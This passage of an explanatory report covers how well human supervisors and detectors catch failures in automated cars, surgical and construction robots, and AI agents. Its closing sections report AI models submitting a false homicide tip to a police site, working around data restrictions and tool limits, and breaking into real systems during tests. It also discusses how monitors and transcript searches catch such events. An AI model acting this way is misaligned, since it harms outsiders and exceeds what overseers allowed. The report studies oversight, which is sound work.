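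Drivers could take control quickly without being ready to drive. At one site, only 12% of participants fully put the phone game away before driving, compared with at least 90% for a magazine. The average takeover times were still similar, at 4.6 seconds with the game and 4.3 seconds with the magazine. Participants rarely checked their mirrors. After taking over, they were supposed to slow down for roadworks or speed up with the traffic, but 16.6% of participants at one site and 10.4% at the other did not reach the target speed within 30 seconds.

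Other research separates the speed of a takeover from its quality. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds' warning of a collision ahead. Drivers with better situational awareness responded sooner, but how well they steered round the obstacle depended more on their *spare capacity* (their ability minus the demands of the task). A supervisor who has to watch three robots and answer messages may therefore take over promptly but do it badly.

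*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on how drivers take back control from automated driving systems. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning added sound or vibration to a visual signal, and when they were not holding a device. On real roads, drivers responded faster than in simulators, but their attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to normal.

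Simulator experiments may therefore overstate the time to the first movement, but most of these experiments also leave out the effects of a long shift. The automated drives lasted no more than four minutes in the UK experiment and one minute in the study by Liang and colleagues. Someone who takes over in four seconds after a short drive may not be able to do the same after six hours of watching.

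### Failures without a warning

A *silent failure* is a failure that triggers no warning. For example, the arm may mistake a hand for an empty part of the bench and move towards it while its detector reports nothing unusual. The supervisor then has to notice the problem unaided.

In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested whether 48 drivers would take over when a simulated car failed to respond to a hazard. Each driver's route included six of these silent failures, with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%.

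Drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds left before the collision. This safety margin was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones. Failures to take over were also more common at night and when hazards were hidden.

The researchers gave some of the drivers displays on the windscreen. Boxes around the objects detected by the car increased drivers' situational awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. A line showing the car's planned path increased trust compared with no display. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. A team should therefore test whether its display helps supervisors catch failures, since a display that mainly increases trust could make over-trust worse.

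An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) exposed each of 30 drivers to 12 silent failures in a driving simulator. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) In each failure, the automation switched itself off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, with only a small change on the dashboard to show it. The drivers caught all 360 failures, but the car still strayed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them while the driver also had a touchscreen task.

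The drivers knew that failures were coming, and one came every few minutes. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for the first failure of a given kind to 1.6 seconds for the third, probably because they had learned to expect failures. The drivers in the study by Wang and colleagues had practised on a silent failure beforehand. A supervisor who sees one real failure a month would probably do worse than the drivers in either study.

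Response time alone could also be misleading. Drivers responded faster on bends than on straight roads, but 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, where the car needed more correction. Checking where people are looking is not enough either. Louw and colleagues describe a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a rubbish bag even though they were looking at it.

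### Combining the detector and the person

Suppose the arm's detector catches 90% of dangerous failures, and the supervisor responds in time to 80% of those alarms. Together they avert

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Out of 100 dangerous failures, the detector misses 10 and the supervisor responds too late to 18, so 28 still cause harm. Reporting only the detector's 90% detection rate would understate the remaining harm by almost two-thirds. Improving the detector to 99% would raise the share of failures prevented from 72% to 79%, while having the supervisor stop 95% of detected failures in time would raise it to about 86%.

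The supervisor may also notice some failures that the detector misses. If the supervisor stops three of those ten in time, the total rises from 72% to 75%. A supervisor who has come to rely on the alarm will probably notice fewer of these failures. Teams should therefore measure supervisors' responses with and without an alarm separately.

Late responses also lower the break-even rate for false alarms. In the example where the damage is as bad as 10 resets, suppose that a late response still leads to a reset but prevents no damage. If the detector and supervisor avert 72% of the damage instead of all of it, the break-even rate falls from 47% to about 34%.

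Whether a response is in time depends on three delays, which together must be shorter than the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

detection time + human response time + stopping time.

If the blade is 40 cm from the mechanic's hand and approaching at 20 cm per second, it will reach the hand in two seconds. If the detector takes 0.5 seconds to raise an alarm and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the supervisor has 1.3 seconds to react. The drivers in the study by Louw and colleagues took longer than that on average, even when they were expecting a failure. Limiting the arm to 10 cm per second near people would double the time to contact and give the supervisor 3.3 seconds. An automatic stop would take only 0.7 seconds, so it would prevent contact even at the original speed.

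For a blade near a hand, an automatic stop is the better first response, provided that the arm can stop safely. The person can then take more than two seconds to decide whether to restart it. A supervisor is more useful against dangers that develop slowly or that the detector was not built to recognise.

### How to test a supervisor

A team can find out whether its supervisors prevent harm by planting faults, much as researchers do in simulators, but under normal working conditions:

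1. For each dangerous failure, work out the last moment at which a stop or takeover would still work. Restarts in a simulator, as in RESCUE, can provide a first estimate, which the team should check on the real arm with a blunt tool and a dummy hand.
2. Plant faults at unpredictable times. Some should trigger the alarm and others should be silent. Use the dummy hand in many normal runs as well, so that its appearance doesn't give the test away.
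3. Leave the detector's real false alarms in place, because they affect how people respond to the next alarm.
4. Run the test over whole shifts, including nights if people work them, with the usual breaks, side tasks and number of robots per person.
5. Record when each fault begins, when the alarm sounds, when the person acts and when the arm stops. Also record whether the action made the situation safe.
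6. Report the share of faults that people stopped in time, separately for faults with and without an alarm and for early and late in the shift. Count a fault that nobody noticed as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average response time.

The average response time can be within the limit even when some responses come too late. Suppose a supervisor has three seconds to prevent an injury, and responds to four faults in 1.5 seconds each and to a fifth in eight. The average is 2.8 seconds, but one fault in five would have caused an injury.

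Testing whether supervisors stop faults in time takes many hours, because the faults must be rare enough not to keep people unnaturally alert. With two faults in each eight-hour shift, collecting 60 faults takes 30 shifts, or 240 hours of supervision. If supervisors stop 48 of the 60 in time, their estimated success rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 89%. With a detector that catches 90% of failures, they would avert roughly 61% to 80% of the harm. The true uncertainty is larger if only a few people took part, or if the detector's 90% is also an estimate.

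The team can complete most of these hours during ordinary supervised work. It could also keep planting occasional faults after the test ends, to show whether performance is slipping and to give supervisors a reason to keep watching.

Supervisors also need the authority to stop the arm without asking anyone. They cannot act within two seconds if they have to call a manager, and they will learn to wait until they are sure if they are reprimanded for each needless stop. The break-even calculation can help managers judge when a stop is justified. In the example with damage, the loss from a needless stop is about 2.5 resets and the loss from an undetected failure is 10.5 plus a reset, so stopping is worthwhile even when the supervisor thinks failure is much less likely than not.

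The stop control needs its own test. Engineers should press it while the arm is moving at full speed, measure how far the blade travels before it stops, and confirm that no other software can delay or cancel the command. They should repeat the whole test whenever the policy, the alarm threshold, the length of shifts or the number of supervisors changes. Uber's move from two people per car to one should have required a new test before the cars went back on public roads.

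## Judging the evidence from driving, surgery, industry and software agents

A team can plant faults during ordinary shifts to measure how well its own supervisors protect people from a particular robot. Most published results come from settings much less like the team's workshop, such as video games, laboratory benches and public roads, so the team has to judge how far those results apply.

### A scale of evidence

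It helps to sort studies by how closely their setting resembles real use.

| Setting | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with scripted experts | Thousands of repeatable runs with known right answers | Human mistakes, delays and disagreements |
| Simulation with people | Late, tired or inconsistent human reactions | Friction, faulty cameras and real danger |
| Laboratory hardware | Real contact, sensors and delays | Conditions that nobody planned |
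| Supervised field use | Unplanned conditions and members of the public | What the system would have done without its supervisor |
| Field use without constant supervision | A record of harm with nobody ready to step in | Places and conditions that the operator avoids |

Most of the work on inferring constraints from demonstrations belongs in the top two rows, as do the Atari experiments with blockers, where people supervised but harm occurred only in the game. HIL-SERL and FAIL-Detect got as far as laboratory tests. Very few methods that depend on human input have a published safety record from use in the field.

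Some questions are better studied in a less realistic setting. The restarts in RESCUE, for example, were possible only in a simulator. Supervised field use can be worse than a laboratory for measuring a policy, because a good supervisor prevents the failures that a researcher wants to count.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a robot fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

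p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The simpler 3/n is an approximation to this formula, and it is slightly too high when n is small.

| Trials, all without a failure | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that drops one tool in seven still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without dropping any. A result of "100% success" in 20 trials therefore rules out a very high failure rate, but the robot could still be unreliable.

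Even these bounds overstate a policy's reliability if a team tests many versions and reports the best. Suppose ten versions each fail 10% of the time. Any one version has a 12% chance of succeeding in all of 20 trials, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 73%. The team should pick its version first and then test it on new trials.

Pooling results across tasks can also be misleading. AutoSERL succeeded in all 300 runs, which puts its failure rate below 1% for an equal mix of its six tasks. But each task had only 50 runs, so the failure rate on any one of them could still be as high as 5.8%.

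### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes the distance they cover. Other robotaxi companies do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. IIHS researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

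These reports are hard to compare with human crash records because robotaxi companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, the researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

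Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, that is 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent overall.

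Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Human drivers, at their usual rate, would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or a death over these miles. Waymo's cars had about three. The count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be a reduction of more than 80%.

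The human figures depend on several choices. Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that last assumption, the human injury rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The company has not been able to adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier. None of these factors seems large enough to reverse the result.

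Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a contrary analysis, in which researchers at Hunter College in New York found Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death to be 1.5 times higher than that of New York City's taxi and other for-hire drivers. Professional drivers are a tougher standard than average drivers, and a reasonable one for a taxi. But if the researchers counted serious crashes as Waymo does, their result would imply that New York's for-hire drivers have a rate below 0.01 per million miles, at most a tenth of the rate for ordinary drivers in any of Waymo's cities. It is more likely that the researchers and Waymo count serious crashes differently than that the gap is so large. Waymo agrees that taxi drivers would be an informative comparison, but considers public data on them inadequate.

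This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them. It is much weaker evidence about any method of learning from people, because a crash rate cannot show how much of the result came from human demonstrations, years of supervised testing, or rules and sensors that engineers designed.

It is also weak evidence about other companies. Walford reports that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, had covered nearly 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the 95% upper bound on its injury-crash rate would be about 6.8 per million miles, higher than the human rate in Waymo's cities. Long-distance lorries need a different human comparison, but Aurora has covered too few miles for crash counts to show whether its lorries are safer than human drivers. To show a serious-injury rate below 0.23 per million miles,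 a company would need about 13 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

Crash counts also leave out failures that don't cause crashes. A power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, and NHTSA has ordered developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews. An event that affects every car at once can overwhelm support staff who cope well on a normal day. If each stalled car needed three minutes of attention and 40 staff were available, clearing 1,600 cars would take two hours.

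### Test drivers, owners and remote operators

People supervise automated cars in three main ways in 2026. Test drivers sit at the wheel of cars that companies are still developing. Owners supervise partial automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, in their own cars and must be ready to take over at all times. Remote operators drive or guide a car when it gets stuck.

Test drivers can be hurt without a crash. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. They list at least 24 injuries to people testing Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025, caused by sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo braked so hard when it detected children ahead that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Zoox test drivers blamed some of the hard braking on the software's mistaken detections of objects.

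These injuries show that a false alarm can cause harm even when the response is only to stop. Uber had delayed its car's emergency braking partly to avoid false alarms, with fatal results in Tempe. Braking at once is still the better choice when a person is in the road, but the calculation of a break-even false alarm rate should include the injuries that mistaken braking causes to people in the car.

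IIHS warns that monotony wears down owners' attention and that many owners trust the technology too much, which fits the experiments on supervisors' reactions. Crash reports alone cannot show how much this matters, because owners choose when to switch the system on, and many will prefer easy roads in good weather. A carmaker that compares those miles with all human driving will make its system look safer than it is. A fair comparison would use the same model of car on the same roads with the system on and off, and would include crashes in the seconds after an owner takes over.

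Remote takeovers can cause crashes too. In a case that Walford describes, a Tesla Model Y stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla's report to NHTSA was the first to list the driver as remote, though two earlier incidents had also involved remote intervention. Nobody can tell from these three incidents whether remote driving is dangerous, because the crash reports do not include the number of takeovers.

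### Why a supervised crash rate hides the supervisor

Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while a person was supervising and 64 were driverless. These counts don't show whether supervision helps. Companies do not have to report how far they drive or whether a person was at the wheel, so the crash rate per supervised mile can't be calculated from public data.

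Knowing the distance would not solve the problem. Let d be the number of situations per million miles that would end in a crash without help, s the share of them that the supervisor prevents, and c the number of crashes that supervisors cause. The observed crash rate is

d(1 − s) + c.

Very different cars can produce the same rate:

| Car and supervisor | d | s | c | Observed rate | Rate with no supervisor |
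|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe car, supervisor contributes nothing | 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky car, good supervisor | 8 | 75% | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Dangerous car, excellent supervisor | 40 | 95% | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Risky car, supervisor helps but also causes crashes | 5 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Removing the supervisor would leave the crash rate unchanged for the car in the top row but multiply it by 20 for the car in the third row. The observed rate doesn't show this difference, so anyone who looked only at that rate would think these cars equally ready to drive alone.

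Takeover records help to separate the cases. Supervisors make 38 necessary takeovers per million miles in the third row and none in the first. But supervisors also take over when they don't need to, so a high count could come from a dangerous car or a nervous supervisor. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done next. Planted faults give a second estimate of s that does not depend on the simulator predicting the car's behaviour correctly.

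Comparing supervised miles with driverless ones is also biased against supervision. Companies tend to use test drivers in new cities and with new software, and to remove them where the cars already do well. Supervised cars could therefore crash more often even if every supervisor prevented several crashes a year. The cleanest test would randomly assign cars to run with or without a supervisor, using the same software on similar routes. A responsible company would run that test only with software it already trusted, so the supervisor's contribution is hardest to measure with untested software, where it is largest.

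### Surgical robots

Surgeons still steer most surgical robots by hand. Each operation can therefore provide demonstrations, and researchers have begun training robots on them. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a detector for such robots. Like FAIL-Detect, it learns only from successful runs, but it judges how the scene changes instead of how unusual each image looks. It works as follows:

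1. One network compresses each camera image into a smaller set of numbers.
2. A second network takes four successive images and the next four commanded movements, and learns what the camera normally shows at the end of those movements.
3. While the robot works, the software runs the actual image backwards through the second network. As in FAIL-Detect's logpZO, the score is the squared distance of the result from zero.

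If a needle slips as the robot grips and lifts it, every image may look ordinary, but the needle does not move as it should after the robot's command. Removing the commanded movements from the calculation reduced the share of failures caught from 95.6% to 83.4%.

The detector was tested on four tasks. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were simulated. Pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube) were done with a real research version of the da Vinci surgical robot on synthetic tissue. No test involved animal tissue or a patient. The threshold for each task was set from 19 successful runs, with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

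The policy produced 90 of the 320 test failures by itself. The researchers staged the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, covering the view with simulated blood or freezing the camera image.

| | Camera on the robot's wrist | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures caught | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Failures the policy produced itself | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Staged failures | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| False alarms in 80 successful runs | 2.5% | 0% |

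The headline figure of 95.6% is good, and far better than the 61.9% that logpZO achieved with the same camera and false alarm rate. For a hospital, the 87.8% detection rate on the policy's own failures is more useful, because those are the kind a robot would produce in use. The detector missed 11 of those 90 failures, and the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 7% to 21%. The result also depends on a camera close to the instrument. With the fixed camera, the detector missed four out of five of the policy's own failures, and Huang and colleagues note that clinical use may require other camera positions.

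The perfect scores in the detailed results come from few cases, so the true miss rates could be well above zero. In simulation, the detector caught all 20 dropped needles, but its miss rate for that failure could be as high as 14%. On the real robot, it caught all 10 cases in which the gripper lost hold of the tissue, but its miss rate there could be as high as 26%.

The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, but this delay rose to 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second would travel 34 mm in that time. The study did not test whether stopping at the alarm would have prevented an injury, and the method includes no movement to recover from a failure. It also counts all failures equally, so a dropped needle would count as much as a torn artery.

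Another project, described in *SRT-H* (2025), used real tissue. Its robot learned from demonstrations and from corrections in ordinary language, such as an instruction to move one arm to the left. One network chooses the instructions and another turns them into movements, so the robot can also correct itself. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders removed from pigs, completing all eight without human help.

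This demonstrates impressive skill, since the organs differed in shape and the robot had not seen them before. But eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of 31%. Removed organs also do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Both projects belong in the laboratory row of the scale, and neither provides a patient injury rate.

### Fitting windows with an installer in the loop

A prefabricated window may have only 2 mm to spare on each side of its opening. If the robot holding it tilts slightly, the frame can jam, and pushing harder makes the jam worse. Skilled installers know when to pull back, turn the frame a little and try again, but they find it hard to write this knowledge down as rules.

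Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, tried to teach a simulated robot to install a window. Like HIL-SERL, their method combines recorded demonstrations, human takeovers when the frame is about to jam, and a reward at the end if the window's position is acceptable. The main difference is that the policy chooses short sequences of movements, such as retreat, turn and reinsert, instead of one movement at a time. This makes it easier to learn recoveries whose early steps seem to undo progress.

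After three hours of practice, the robot seated every window in the tests by itself. It reached 95% success after about half an hour in the simpler of two experiments and an hour and a half in the other, where starting positions varied more. Jin and colleagues report that the installer contributed 12 to 15 minutes in total.

The takeovers alone would require very little labour for such a delicate task, but counting only them leaves out the time spent watching. If an installer watches throughout, the total is three hours, and the takeovers make up only 7% to 8% of it. A building firm could still find this worthwhile, as long as it budgets for the watching.

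The study measured task success and effort through the success rate, training time, minutes of takeover, the fall in interventions and the stage at which failures occurred. Its listed measures do not include harms such as cracked glass, excessive force or a worker struck by a moving frame.

The researchers state that their figures are not guaranteed to hold on a building site. A simulator was a sensible way to study jams without breaking anything. The next step should be a test on a real frame with force sensors and a stated limit on contact force, with every breach of that limit counted, including those in successful runs.

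### Software agents and the false police tip

Language models now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. An agent can do harm by sending a form, running a command on someone else's computer or reading data it has no right to see, rather than by directly injuring someone. Supervising agents is also a different problem, because one company may run millions of agent tasks, too fast for any person to follow.

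On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a real case.

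The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Officers then found the message in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

The recipient's spam check, not Anthropic's monitoring, therefore prevented the harm. This was partly luck, because a more convincing tip might have reached a detective or a grieving family, and 81 days would have been far too late to withdraw it. A team should separately record the time taken to detect an event and to tell those affected, because delays in each have different remedies.

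The case also shows that a failure can look like ordinary behaviour. The model's job was to use web pages, which normally includes filling in forms, so a detector that scores how unusual each action is could easily have missed this one. The submission was wrong because of who received it and because its content was invented, so a monitor would need to check both before the model pressed "submit". A simpler safeguard would be to bar the model from submitting any form to a real organisation during a test.

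Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the findings into four kinds of action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In most of them, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

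A supervisor who judges agents only by whether they finish would encourage this behaviour, because the workaround looks like success. In *Road Runner*, the agent likewise found a way to score that its blocker had not learned to stop.

### Searching the records afterwards

An earlier case shows how a review can miss events even when people know what they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

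Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three of the incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts from runs in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January that had gone undetected for about seven months.

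The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done this alone. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each would take more than 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years. The size of the search is reassuring, but it does not establish the miss rate. The search found all four known incidents, which is still compatible with missing up to 53% of such incidents. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it could share blind spots with the models it was checking.

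Random checks of the unflagged transcripts would not help much with events this rare. If reviewers checked 3,000 of them and found nothing, the upper bound on the incident rate would be one in 1,000, which would still allow for about 472,000 incidents. Planted incidents would be more informative. If a team hid 59 realistic ones among the records and the search found them all, the miss rate for incidents of that kind would be below 5%.

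The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for cars. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but in many of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. Three in the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched is one in 47,000, a rate about 2,600 times as high. Neither figure is an accident rate for ordinary use, because the models had been asked to attack computer systems in tests that lacked some of the usual safeguards.

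Anthropic has since added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a clear improvement on finding out months later, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because that test involved real web pages and the model's internet access was expected.

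Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders even if every monitor fails, but it makes the tests less realistic, so they will provide weaker evidence about how agents behave on the open web. The trade-off is reasonable while detection takes weeks, but someone will still have to test the agents on the open web under supervision before relying on them there.

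### The evidence by setting

| Setting | Human contribution | Strongest evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Supervised testing before and alongside driverless use | 220.6 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas | How much of the result came from human input; comparable data from other companies |
| Cars with a test driver or owner | Watching and taking over | Crash reports, and simulator experiments on takeovers | Miles, takeovers and what each takeover prevented |
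| Cars with a remote operator | Driving a stuck car from a distance | Individual crash reports | The number of remote takeovers, and performance when many cars need help at once |
| Surgical robots | Demonstrations and corrections in ordinary language | 76 of 80 failures caught on a real robot with synthetic tissue; eight of eight procedures completed on pig organs | Tests in living tissue, and proof that an alarm prevents injury |
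| Window installation | Demonstrations, takeovers and a final check | Every window seated in simulation | Real windows, contact forces, damage and injuries |
| Software agents | Reviewing records and responding to alerts | A search of 481 million transcripts that found all four known break-ins again | The miss rate on planted incidents, and the usual time from event to detection |
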